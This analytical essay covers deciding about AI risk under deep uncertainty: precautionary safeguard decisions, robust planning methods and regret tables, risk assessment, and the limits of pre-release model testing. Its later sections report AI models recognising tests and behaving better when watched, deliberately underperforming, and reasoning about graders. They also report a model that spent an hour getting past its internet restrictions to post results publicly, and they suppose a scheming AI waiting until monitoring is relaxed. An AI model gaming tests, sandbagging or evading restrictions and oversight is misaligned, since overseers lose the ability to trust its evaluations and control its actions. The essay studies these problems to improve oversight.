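The European Commission's guidelines require officials to treat comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference, and forbid arbitrary distinctions based on where a product comes from or how it was produced. Officials would therefore have to protect people to the same degree from a natural poison in a potato and an equally harmful pesticide residue. But a company could stop using the pesticide, which might well be an objective ground for choosing a different remedy.

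### "Cannot rule out" decisions in AI

AI companies have begun to act on rules of this kind. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for the first time. The company had clearly ruled out the need for these safeguards with earlier models. It could no longer do so with Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

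The decision has all the parts of a precautionary rule. The harm condition was that a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The knowledge condition was that Anthropic couldn't rule this out. The remedy was to protect the weights better against theft and to block a narrow range of dangerous requests, while still releasing the model. As in the Wingspread arrangement, but on a small scale, the proponent, Anthropic, had to show that the model was safe enough to go without these measures.

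OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety rules, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, for Bloomberg, that by December the company was planning as though each new model could be "High" risk, in a programme mainly concerned with cybersecurity. It planned to train models to handle harmful requests safely, add more layers of protection and set up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders.

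Both companies went further in February 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to say whether its models were close to a threshold for automating AI research. For Claude Opus 4.6, it chose to write the more detailed risk report that the higher safety level would require, rather than argue about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

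These decisions avoid the worst of Sunstein's objection because the remedy is a set of limited safeguards rather than a ban. But safeguards also harm legitimate users. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology a day, 10 of them from people who want to make a weapon. A filter that stops 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will reject about 5,000 legitimate questions a day from students, doctors and researchers. That may be justified if it prevents an epidemic, but it is harder to justify if the 9 would have failed anyway. The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the sender intends to exploit it or repair it.

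The knowledge condition can also lose its meaning as testing becomes less informative. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that a company's tests wrongly clear 5% of those. If the tests also clear 90% of the safe models, then a model they fail to clear has about a 51% chance of being dangerous. If the models improve until the tests can clear only 20% of the safe ones, the company will be unable to rule out danger for more than four models in five, and each of those will have only about a 12% chance of being dangerous. The company will then take precautions far more often, on much weaker grounds. Sachs's argument partly answers this concern, because a company that finds the safeguards expensive has a reason to pay for better tests.

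A more basic complaint is that the same company makes the model, designs the tests, decides what counts as ruling something out and chooses the remedy. It can also rewrite the rules it sets for itself. The participants at Wingspread wanted an open and democratic process that included anyone who might be affected. The European Commission likewise holds that deciding how much risk is acceptable to society is a political responsibility.

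Hansson's test of alternative causes reveals another gap in voluntary rules. If someone blocked by one company's filter can get the same help from a rival's model, the filter prevents very little. This weakens the argument for one company's safeguards and strengthens the argument for rules that bind all companies.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already obliged to make such rules. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, combined with the duty to protect life under human rights law. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that states must not wait for certainty, because people generally agree that the risk isn't zero and the harm would be so great.

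A nonzero risk is not enough on its own to justify strict rules, because there is also a nonzero chance that regulation would delay a vaccine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. Druzin and colleagues also discuss why people might be unable to switch off a system more capable than themselves, or to give it the aims they intended. Those are reasons to worry about AI in particular, and they would give a state a better case for strict rules.

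## Planning methods for deep uncertainty

A precautionary rule may justify acting before anyone has proved that a technology is harmful, but somebody still has to choose what to do. People who plan reservoirs and sea walls have a similar problem, because they must settle on a design decades before they know what the climate will be like. Over the past 25 years or so, they have developed methods that don't depend on agreed probabilities. They look for a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures and that they can change later.

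### Robust Decision Making

RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 and uses it for decisions about water supplies, energy and coasts. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) trace it to two older planning techniques: writing stories about two or three possible futures, and looking for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false. RDM does both by computer, with far more futures than anyone could write by hand.

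Analysts begin with proposed strategies and a way to measure success. They build a computer model of the situation and give each uncertain quantity a plausible range instead of a best guess. They run every strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of values from these ranges. An algorithm then searches the results for a simple description of the conditions in which a strategy fails, such as a long drought combined with fast population growth. The analysts revise the strategy to cope with those conditions and repeat the process.

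Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in a model economy with many different consumers. The consumers' energy choices affected the economy and government policy, which then affected their later choices. Robalino and Lempert couldn't test every possible set of values for the quantities in the model, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative sets, and then concentrated on the five quantities that mattered most to the decision.

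Combining a tax with a subsidy could beat a tax alone if consumers had different preferences and the new technology either became more productive at larger scale or let people learn about it by adopting it. A government considering a subsidy would still have to judge whether these conditions hold. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that robust decision making (RDM) "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider.

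Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that much of what these planning methods contribute is help with structuring the decision. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table of options, states of the world and consequences, and ask which option is rational. Applied researchers put more work into drawing up the table.

One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of Boston's water supply by Brown and colleagues. They started with the plan of leaving the reservoirs unchanged, and counted it as adequate if the city had at least a 95% chance of meeting all its demand in any year. They worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall that would push reliability below 95%. Warmer weather increases evaporation, so the city needs more rain. On a graph of temperature against rainfall, a single diagonal line separates the climates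 that are too dry from those that are wet enough.

Climate scientists then have to judge only which side of the line the future climate will fall on, which is easier than forecasting Massachusetts weather in detail. But "too dry" covers both slight and disastrous shortages. Helgeson also notes that the line may suit other plans less well. If the city built a bigger reservoir, it would have enough water in some climates that had been too dry.

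### Adaptive pathways and info-gap analysis

Planners who use adaptive pathways map possible measures instead of choosing a single plan for the whole century. They estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop working and mark which measures they could switch to at that point. They monitor signposts to find out whether those conditions are approaching, and they start to switch when a signpost reaches a reading called a trigger.

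The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If a sea wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres, raising the wall takes ten years, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the work must start by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres. If the sea is rising twice as fast, the work must start by 30 centimetres.

Info-gap analysis instead starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan stopped being acceptable. In symbols, the robustness of plan x is:

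h*(x) = the largest h for which x still meets the requirement at every value within h of the estimate

Suppose engineers expect the sea to rise by 40 centimetres by 2100. A wall built for a rise of 50 centimetres will still work if the rise is 25% more than expected, and one built for 60 will still work if it is 50% more. If both are affordable, the method favours the higher wall. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dasco, who recommend this criterion and summarise it as "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome".

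A safety margin helps only if the estimate is roughly right. A margin of 50% gives little protection if the true figure could be ten times the estimate, which is easy to imagine for the harm from a new technology.

### A regret table for releasing a model

Suppose a developer has finished an AI model. It can release the model to everyone at once, release it in stages to a growing number of users, or hold it back. The model may have no serious defect, a defect that shows early among the first users, or a defect that shows only at scale, when millions of people and many other computer systems rely on it. The figures below are invented, and they represent the benefits to society minus the harm:

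| | No defect | Defect shows early | Defect shows only at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 100 | −50 | −400 |
| Staged release | 80 | 40 | −80 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option would have yielded there. If there is no defect, for example, wide release is best with 100, so staged release has a regret of 20 and holding back has a regret of 100. Working through the other columns gives:

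| Regret | No defect | Defect shows early | Defect shows only at scale | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 | 90 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Holding back | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose staged release. A developer who follows maximin, the rule that Gardiner restricts to special cases, would hold the model back, because the worst outcome of doing so is 0. Regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, so minimising it favours doing nothing less than maximin does.

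The choice of staged release depends on how well staging is assumed to limit harm. In the last column, staging reduces the loss from 400 to 80. If it reduced the loss only to 120, the largest regret for staged release would be 120, and holding back would be chosen instead, with a largest regret of 100. The two options tie at a loss of 100, so in info-gap terms, the actual loss can exceed the estimate of 80 by up to 25% before the choice changes.

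Whether staging works that well depends largely on speed. Suppose the developer doubles the number of users every month, and the defect first causes harm when the model reaches 10% of its eventual users. If it takes two months for anyone to connect the reports and another month to withdraw the model, the release will have reached 80% of users. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the loss will be 320 instead of 80. To keep it to 80, the developer would have to double the number of users no more than once every three months.

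Minimising the largest regret can also lead to a different choice when a regulator bans an option that nobody following the rule would have chosen, though such a ban shouldn't matter. Wide release is such an option here. If it is banned, the best possible result without a defect falls from 100 to 80. The largest regret from holding back also falls to 80, the same as for staged release. A loss of 81 in the last column would then make holding back the better choice.

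Analysts who use RDM often prefer the looser standard of choosing a strategy with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust satisficing. They found no guidance on how small the regret has to be, and they ask whether the standard depends on hidden probabilities.

Their concern comes partly from Starr's domain criterion, a rule that Lempert has cited as an inspiration. Someone following it considers every possible way to assign probabilities to the scenarios, gives each assignment equal weight, and picks the option with the highest expected value under the most assignments. In the release example, staged release is best under about 66% of assignments, holding back under 33% and wide release under 1%.

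Staging's strong result depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios. If the analyst splits the last column in two, according to whether the defect at scale affects banks or hospitals, and leaves all the losses as they were, holding back comes out ahead in about 61% of assignments and staging falls to 39%, although nothing about the model has changed. Counting assignments equally doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but it is itself a judgement about likelihood, and it favours whatever kind of scenario the analyst has described in the most detail. The same problem can arise in a large simulation if analysts count the futures in which a plan fails, since the count depends on how they chose the futures. Splitting a column in this way doesn't change the largest regrets.

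If the developer is willing to use probabilities, staging has the highest expected value when the chance of a defect at scale is between about 6% and 50%, ignoring defects that show early. Because this range is quite wide, people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on what to do.

### When the plan changes the scenarios

RAND's researchers organise the information for a study of planning under deep uncertainty with a scheme called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are outside the planner's control. L stands for policy levers, the actions the planner can take. R stands for the relations that connect the uncertainties and levers to the results, and M stands for the metrics used to judge success. Analysts vary X to generate scenarios and vary L to generate plans, then run every plan in every scenario.

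This works well for rain and reservoirs. A regret table depends on the same separation, because comparing the figures in a column makes sense only if the column describes the same situation for every plan. Helgeson points out that formal decision theory makes a similar assumption, which people can read as advice to define states that are causally and probabilistically independent of the acts.

A planner can easily break the condition without noticing. Suppose the developer could add a safeguard to the staged release that costs 10 and makes a defect at scale much less likely, but doesn't reduce the harm if one occurs anyway. The row for staging with the safeguard is then 70, 30 and −90, which is 10 worse in every column than staging without it, and its largest regret is 90 instead of 80. The developer would therefore reject the safeguard however much it reduced the chance of a defect. Using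 regret in place of expected cost doesn't avoid the dominance error.

The remedy is again to redefine the states, here by dividing the last column according to what the safeguard would do if the developer used it:

| Regret | No defect | Defect shows early | At scale, but safeguard would prevent it | At scale, and safeguard would fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 | 90 | 470 | 400 | 470 |
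| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Staged release with safeguard | 30 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Holding back | 100 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The safeguard now wins. But it would also win if it worked only one time in a thousand, because the table includes its success as a scenario regardless of how likely that is. So the developer can fix the table by redefining the scenarios, but will still need some idea of the probabilities to tell a good safeguard from a useless one.

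Practitioners usually deal with reactions by moving them from the exogenous uncertainties (X) to the relationships in the model (R). Robalino and Lempert did this by letting consumers in their model respond to a tax. How strongly people respond remains exogenous, and analysts can vary it over a range like any other unknown quantity.

Max Reddel's essay *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) suggests applying the XLRM framework to AI policy. It puts developers' responses to regulation under R, the relationships within the model. It also observes that what counts as exogenous depends on the model, since in principle any quantity is exogenous if nothing else in the model affects it. A planner can therefore make a reaction look external just by leaving out its cause.

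Moving a reaction into R helps only to the extent that the analyst's theory of that reaction is accurate. *Rebooting AI Governance* warns against borrowing standard economic models that assume perfect foresight and balanced markets, since people might respond to rapid progress in AI with surprise or panic. Analysts can model the reaction under several theories, but those theories may all be wrong in the same way.

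### Rivals and signposts

In the release example, holding back yields 0 in every column, which is right only if nobody else releases a similar model. Suppose that if the developer held back, a rival would release its own model widely, with the same defect if there is one, but would reach only half as many people. Holding back would then yield 50, −25 and −200. The largest regret from holding back would rise from 100 to 120, while the largest regret from staged release would fall from 80 to 20. Holding back would become the better choice only if the loss from a staged release exceeded 265.

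If the rival would do the same thing whatever the developer chose, the rival's behaviour would add the same amount to every figure in a column and leave all the regrets unchanged. A developer therefore can't justify a release just by pointing out that its rivals are reckless. It needs a reason to think they would behave worse if it held back.

Even when that reason is sound, the result depends on who is deciding. Each of two competing companies faces the other's decision as an exogenous uncertainty, while a government that regulates both can treat the two decisions as levers. The government can therefore consider a row in which both companies hold back, which neither company could choose on its own.

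Another weakness of adaptive plans is their dependence on signposts. Reading a gauge doesn't affect how fast the sea rises, but testing a model can change how it behaves. If the signpost for a staged release is a safety test, and the model can recognise the test and behave better during it, the developer may move to the next stage because of the defect it was looking for.

The release example shows how reliable the signpost would have to be. If it works, the developer stops in time and loses 80. If it fails, the developer goes on to a full release and loses 400. When the signpost works with probability s, the average loss from a defect at scale is:

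80s + 400(1 − s)

This is below 100 only if s is above 0.9375, so holding back has the smaller regret if the signpost misses more than 1 defect in 16. A developer might show that the miss rate is low enough by planting known defects in copies of the model and counting how many the test finds. But if the model behaves differently during testing, the planted defects may be much easier to find than a real one, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

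A second signpost helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, a model would find it harder to influence hospitals' records of mistaken prescriptions than its own answers in a test. But these records show harm that has already happened, and they take time to collect. A developer who relies on them has to expand more slowly, just as a city has to start raising its sea wall earlier if the work takes longer.

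Planners can also change the table. Helgeson describes how analysts make a provisional choice, look for conditions in which it would fail, and then revise both the options and how they divided up the possible futures. A developer who did this might add an option that depends less on any signpost, such as keeping the model away from power stations and hospitals throughout the release. But the analysts still have to think of the relevant failure. Running a simulation 10,000 times with different numbers can reveal surprising combinations of known factors, but it can't add a factor that nobody put in, so the growth of awareness remains a separate problem.

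### Proposals for using these methods on AI

Researchers have used the methods to analyze water and climate policy, but it is harder to show that the methods improved decisions. Lempert and colleagues accepted in 2006 that this claim needed empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad judged in 2020 that the methods were too new to have a suitable track record, particularly for policies whose effects may last for centuries.

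Lempert (2025) makes a plausible general argument for these methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised, advice that depends on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and involving the public in looking for robust solutions. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he makes a similar case against treating better prediction as the goal of climate science. If he is right, the argument should apply to AI, where forecasts differ even more widely. But these arguments support the general approach and don't establish which AI policy is robust.

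*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes analysing AI policy by simulating governments, companies, users and AI systems as separate agents with their own aims. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another, concentrating on the scenarios where existing plans fail. Researchers would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of further scenarios. The essay gives what it calls very rough sketches of how this might work for fairness and for the risk of human extinction, but it reports no simulation results.

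Such a simulation would probably be most useful for narrow questions. Data from earlier releases could help researchers estimate how quickly a company's users grow and how long it takes to withdraw a model. Researchers have much less evidence about how two governments would behave if one were about to build a superhuman AI, so a model of that would mostly reproduce its authors' assumptions.

Researchers can also look for a robust policy without running a simulation. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse cancel out a different share of those benefits in each. He argues that countries should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from such incidents. A country that adopts advanced AI later than its rivals but suffers less disruption could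 end up with greater net benefits.

An advantage of resilience over staged release is that it doesn't depend on tests predicting a failure. A hospital with working paper records can cope when its AI system fails, even if no test predicted it. However, Jackson assumes sizeable benefits from AI in all four of his futures and varies only the risks. He shows that resilience is an attractive hedge against different amounts of harm, but not how much a country should spend on it if AI turns out to be less useful than expected. He uses the four futures to organise his argument and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

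### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Other researchers think it is too early to give up on probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the methods engineers use for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. To assess a power network, engineers can draw a diagram of its generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each part fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues don't think this works for AI models, which don't divide easily into parts with known failure rates.

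They also compare an AI system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The comparison fits systems that keep learning or that developers frequently retrain. It fits a finished model less well because its weights stay the same, although the model may still cause harm in a way its developers haven't foreseen.

Assessors can instead work through a list of the system's features, including what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they imagine that it is as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm from a system that does something dangerous well, such as deceiving people, and from one that does something useful badly. They then trace the steps from the feature to the harm and record their evidence and assumptions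 at each step.

Assessors who lack the data for exact figures put likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The uncertainty grows quickly along a chain of events. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and assessors put the chance of each, given the ones before it, between 1% and 10%. The chance of all four is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. A regulator who would tolerate a risk of 1 in a million could not tell from this estimate whether the true risk is above or below that limit.

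Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover many possible harms in limited depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They have built a workbook that guides assessors through the process and combines the results into a report card, but that doesn't validate the estimates it produces. Several teams could test the bands by assessing the same system independently and seeing how far their answers differ. For the less severe harms, they could also compare the forecasts with what happened later.

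### Stories that underwriters can price

Assessors can give a probability only to a disaster they have thought of. To help them think of more, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and that a separate group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost.

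The idea comes from an American programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind blowing from the southwest. No such attack had ever happened. The detail matters because an insurer can work out which of its customers have offices downwind, but could do very little with a question about terrorism in general.

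Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has yet conceived of. Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. If underwriters think that catastrophe would happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each time, it adds λξ to the expected annual loss.

Someone who doesn't write such stories might still think of the catastrophe, with probability π. On average, this person's estimate differs from the underwriters' by:

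(π − 1)λξ

Suppose the underwriters expect a certain catastrophe once every 200 years, at a cost of $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $250 million a year. An analyst with a 40% chance of thinking of that catastrophe would leave an average of $150 million a year out of the loss estimate.

This formula measures how far apart two estimates are, not how far either is from the truth. If the underwriters put the risk ten times too high, the analyst who never thought of it might be closer to the right answer. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check". They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, so that they make the total less precise without pushing it in either direction. But underwriters who read the same vivid story and lack the same experience could easily all be wrong in the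 same direction.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should help, since people who have just invented a disaster may find it too convincing. Carpenter and colleagues also hope that pricing the stories will calm exaggerated fears. But they also see the opposite danger, that people who have written many stories may become overconfident and underestimate risks they haven't imagined.

*Dark Speculation* contributes a procedure and a mathematical model of it. The paper includes proofs about how the resulting estimates would behave and an outline of a story in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, but it doesn't yet provide a figure for the risk from AI that a regulator could use.

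Its basic model also treats catastrophes much as a seismologist might treat earthquakes. Each type arrives at random at a constant average rate, so the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next will come. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this may suit even an AI system that is scheming against its developers, because it would avoid being predictable. But a schemer would also have a reason to wait until its chances were good, such as just after a company had relaxed its monitoring, and the rate would then depend on what the company did.

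The procedure could also change the rate being estimated. Carpenter and colleagues want the organisers to publish each story along with the estimates. Defenders could use a published story to close the gap it describes, which would make the estimate too high. An attacker could take the story as a suggestion, as Brown and Cox feared with assessments of terrorist targets. A sufficiently detailed story would be more useful to both defenders and attackers.

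## What tests of frontier AI models can show

Developers test a model before they release it, and the results supply much of the evidence for any estimate of its risk. But a model might behave well only during tests, because it responds to text, and the text of a test can contain signs that the model is being tested. Engineers don't have this problem when they test the ground before building a dam. They drill out samples of rock and press on each one until it breaks. Drilling may damage a sample, but weak rock doesn't become strong during the test.

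A programmer could write software that cleans a car's exhaust only during emissions tests, but an inspector who read the code would find the instruction. If an AI model can tell tests from real use, it learned to do so in training, and its developers have to discover the ability by experiment.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10% of new models are unsafe, and that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a test. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones will pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance, or 2.3%, of being unsafe.

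Now suppose that an unsafe model behaves like a safe one whenever it recognises the test, so that it passes 95% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how often unsafe models recognise the test:

| How often unsafe models recognise the test | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| Always | 95% | 10% |

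In the bottom row, the developer has learned nothing from the test, because the chance that the model is unsafe was already 10% before the test. A pass cuts that chance to 5% or less only if unsafe models recognise the test no more than a third of the time.

More tests help a lot if recognition varies from one test to the next. If an unsafe model has a separate 50% chance of recognising each of ten tests, a model that passes all ten has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. If instead half of unsafe models recognise all of a developer's tests and half recognise none, the chance after ten passes is 5.3%. Another 10,000 tests would not lower it, because they would never catch the models that recognise everything. The tests share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs shared mistakes.

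Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. Developers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when the test shows that it *can* do something dangerous. An example appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports test results and was published with the model. Both names refer to the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release, while Mythos has fewer and goes to vetted users. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with known flaws and asked it to build working attacks. It succeeded fully in 222 of 410 attempts. Those successes show that the model can build such attacks, whether or not it recognised the test.

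A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since a model might deliberately underperform. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 800 records of tests for dangerous abilities and generally found none. In two of the 2,440 records from an earlier check on Claude Mythos 5, a version trained not to refuse requests wrote that it did not intend to try its hardest at part of a dangerous biology task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that this probably had little effect on the results, partly because the model's work seemed no worse than usual.

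### Measuring recognition

The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 also has the more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness. In one scenario, pharmacy software was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model described this as "a classic agentic safety test" and considered which behaviour would count as correct. It decided to raise the alarm but not intervene. That may have been the right choice, but it is hard to know whether the model would have made it in a real pharmacy.

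Anthropic's researchers counted how often the model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. They treated the count as an underestimate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. At the end of each conversation, they also asked the model how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the conversation had been a test. The answers could be overestimates, since the question itself may raise the suspicion.

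Two further methods used the model's internal activity. In one, the researchers measured how strongly this activity matched patterns that appear when a prompt mentions testing or monitoring. In the other, they sampled the activity at 300 points in each conversation, used a tool called a natural language autoencoder to turn each sample into a short description, and counted the descriptions that mentioned a test. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable record of what a model is thinking.

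The question and both internal methods found high rates of recognition across Anthropic's simulated scenarios. The rates were lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions by its employees. These scenarios looked much like real work when judged by the patterns alone, but the other two methods gave them markedly higher scores than real work.

The measures agreed only weakly. Anthropic suggests that each may capture a different kind of awareness, or that some may be noisy. Either way, the measures do not give a single figure for how often Mythos 5 recognises a test, so it is not clear which number to use in the calculation above.

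Writing more realistic tests won't fully solve this problem, because some of the situations that worry developers most will look staged however carefully they write them. The researchers had another model rate each scenario for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. A question about whether money makes people happy scored 1, while a scenario in which the tested model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about undermining security scored 9 or 10. All the measures of recognition rose with suspiciousness.

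A real situation of that kind might look staged too. If so, the model would be as suspicious there as in the test, and its behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour in the real situation. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable supply of records from real situations with comparably high stakes.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and its internal activity could largely be used to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend deserved close attention. By September, Mythos 5.1 mentioned tests about as often as previous models.

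Those mentions may not capture every suspicion a model has. In one simulation, where nobody mentioned a test, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a lonely user who had come to depend on it. The model behaved well, declining to make the user's decisions and suggesting a therapist. But descriptions of its internal activity repeatedly referred to a scored exercise, long before the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay. A developer who counted only written suspicions would have missed this for most of the conversation. Anthropic found the case among records that its monitoring had mostly flagged as concerning, so it doesn't show how often models leave such suspicions unwritten.

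Training may encourage this habit. Developers often have a program or another model grade a model's work during training, and the model can score higher by working out what the grader rewards. At the start of this stage of training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its reasoning in most of the longer coding tasks, though the instructions had not mentioned one. In tasks meant to teach good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness of a grader more worrying in those tasks because it could undermine the company's oversight.

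### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether Mythos 5 behaves differently when it recognises a test, Anthropic's researchers weakened the patterns in its internal activity related to that recognition while the model was running. They used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. They also weakened five irrelevant patterns, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, to check whether any interference would change the model's behaviour.

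When the researchers weakened one pattern, which they had derived from descriptions of an AI behaving differently under observation, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. It was more willing to accept claims of permission that it couldn't check, and to go ahead with actions that required a human's approval. It remained very unlikely to help with weapons. Two other patterns related to testing had smaller and less consistent effects.

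In these runs, the model's reasoning often still identified a problem, but the model went ahead anyway. Anthropic infers that recognising a test may affect whether a model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

This is evidence that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the irrelevant patterns also changed the rate of misbehaviour, sometimes by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may have come from the interference itself. The recognition patterns may also contain other things, since Aranguri and Bloom found that one of them might affect how friendly and conversational a model is.

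The calculation depends on how unsafe models behave when they recognise a test, and Anthropic had no evidence that Mythos 5 was unsafe in that sense. A model with a strong reason to hide something could respond quite differently, so a modest effect in Mythos 5 offers limited reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later Anthropic document, similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

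Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In some records from Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the environment as fake, and it then took an unauthorised action. It might have behaved better if it had thought the consequences were real. In the original example, where models don't recognise the test, a model that fails has a 64% chance of being unsafe. If safe models passed only 80% of the time because they didn't take the test seriously, that chance would fall to 31%.

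But a model that acts recklessly when it thinks its situation isn't real is still dangerous if it can be wrong. Anthropic now tests for this behavior separately and found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to do serious harm after concluding that its situation wasn't real.

Internal measurements can reveal suspicions that a model never expresses in its answers, but the tools are still too limited to establish that it has none. Even a perfect reading of the model during a test would not show how it would behave in untested situations or what future users would ask it to do.

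### The model that kept trying

Tests can also fail when a model isn't trying to look good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI gave some employees access to it and monitored what happened.

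The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before this internal release had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system. The task instructions were to submit them to a public website, so the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its internet access and submitted the results there.

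OpenAI attributes the problem to the persistence that made the model useful. A short test would not have given it an hour to keep trying. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Checks on individual actions could also miss the problem, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI had tested the model under conditions too different from its real work, which is enough to explain this failure without assuming that the model was deceptive or recognized the test. Engineers made a similar mistake when they reused Ariane 4's software on a rocket with a different trajectory. In both cases, longer or more realistic tests might have exposed the problem. The failure therefore differs from ordinary engineering failures in degree, although a general-purpose model can meet a far wider range of situations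 than a rocket can.

### What else a large test can miss

Anthropic's main test of behaviour consists of about 4,100 sessions for each model. An AI examiner plays the users and controls the simulated surroundings, drawing on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios, and an AI judge assesses each session. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge, and used both Mythos 5 and a version of it trained not to refuse as the examiner. If Mythos 5 fails to recognise some kind of bad behaviour, the sessions may neither test for it nor detect it.

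Anthropic lists seven blind spots in this test, including unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. Another is tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's account gives evidence from practice for the concern about long tasks.

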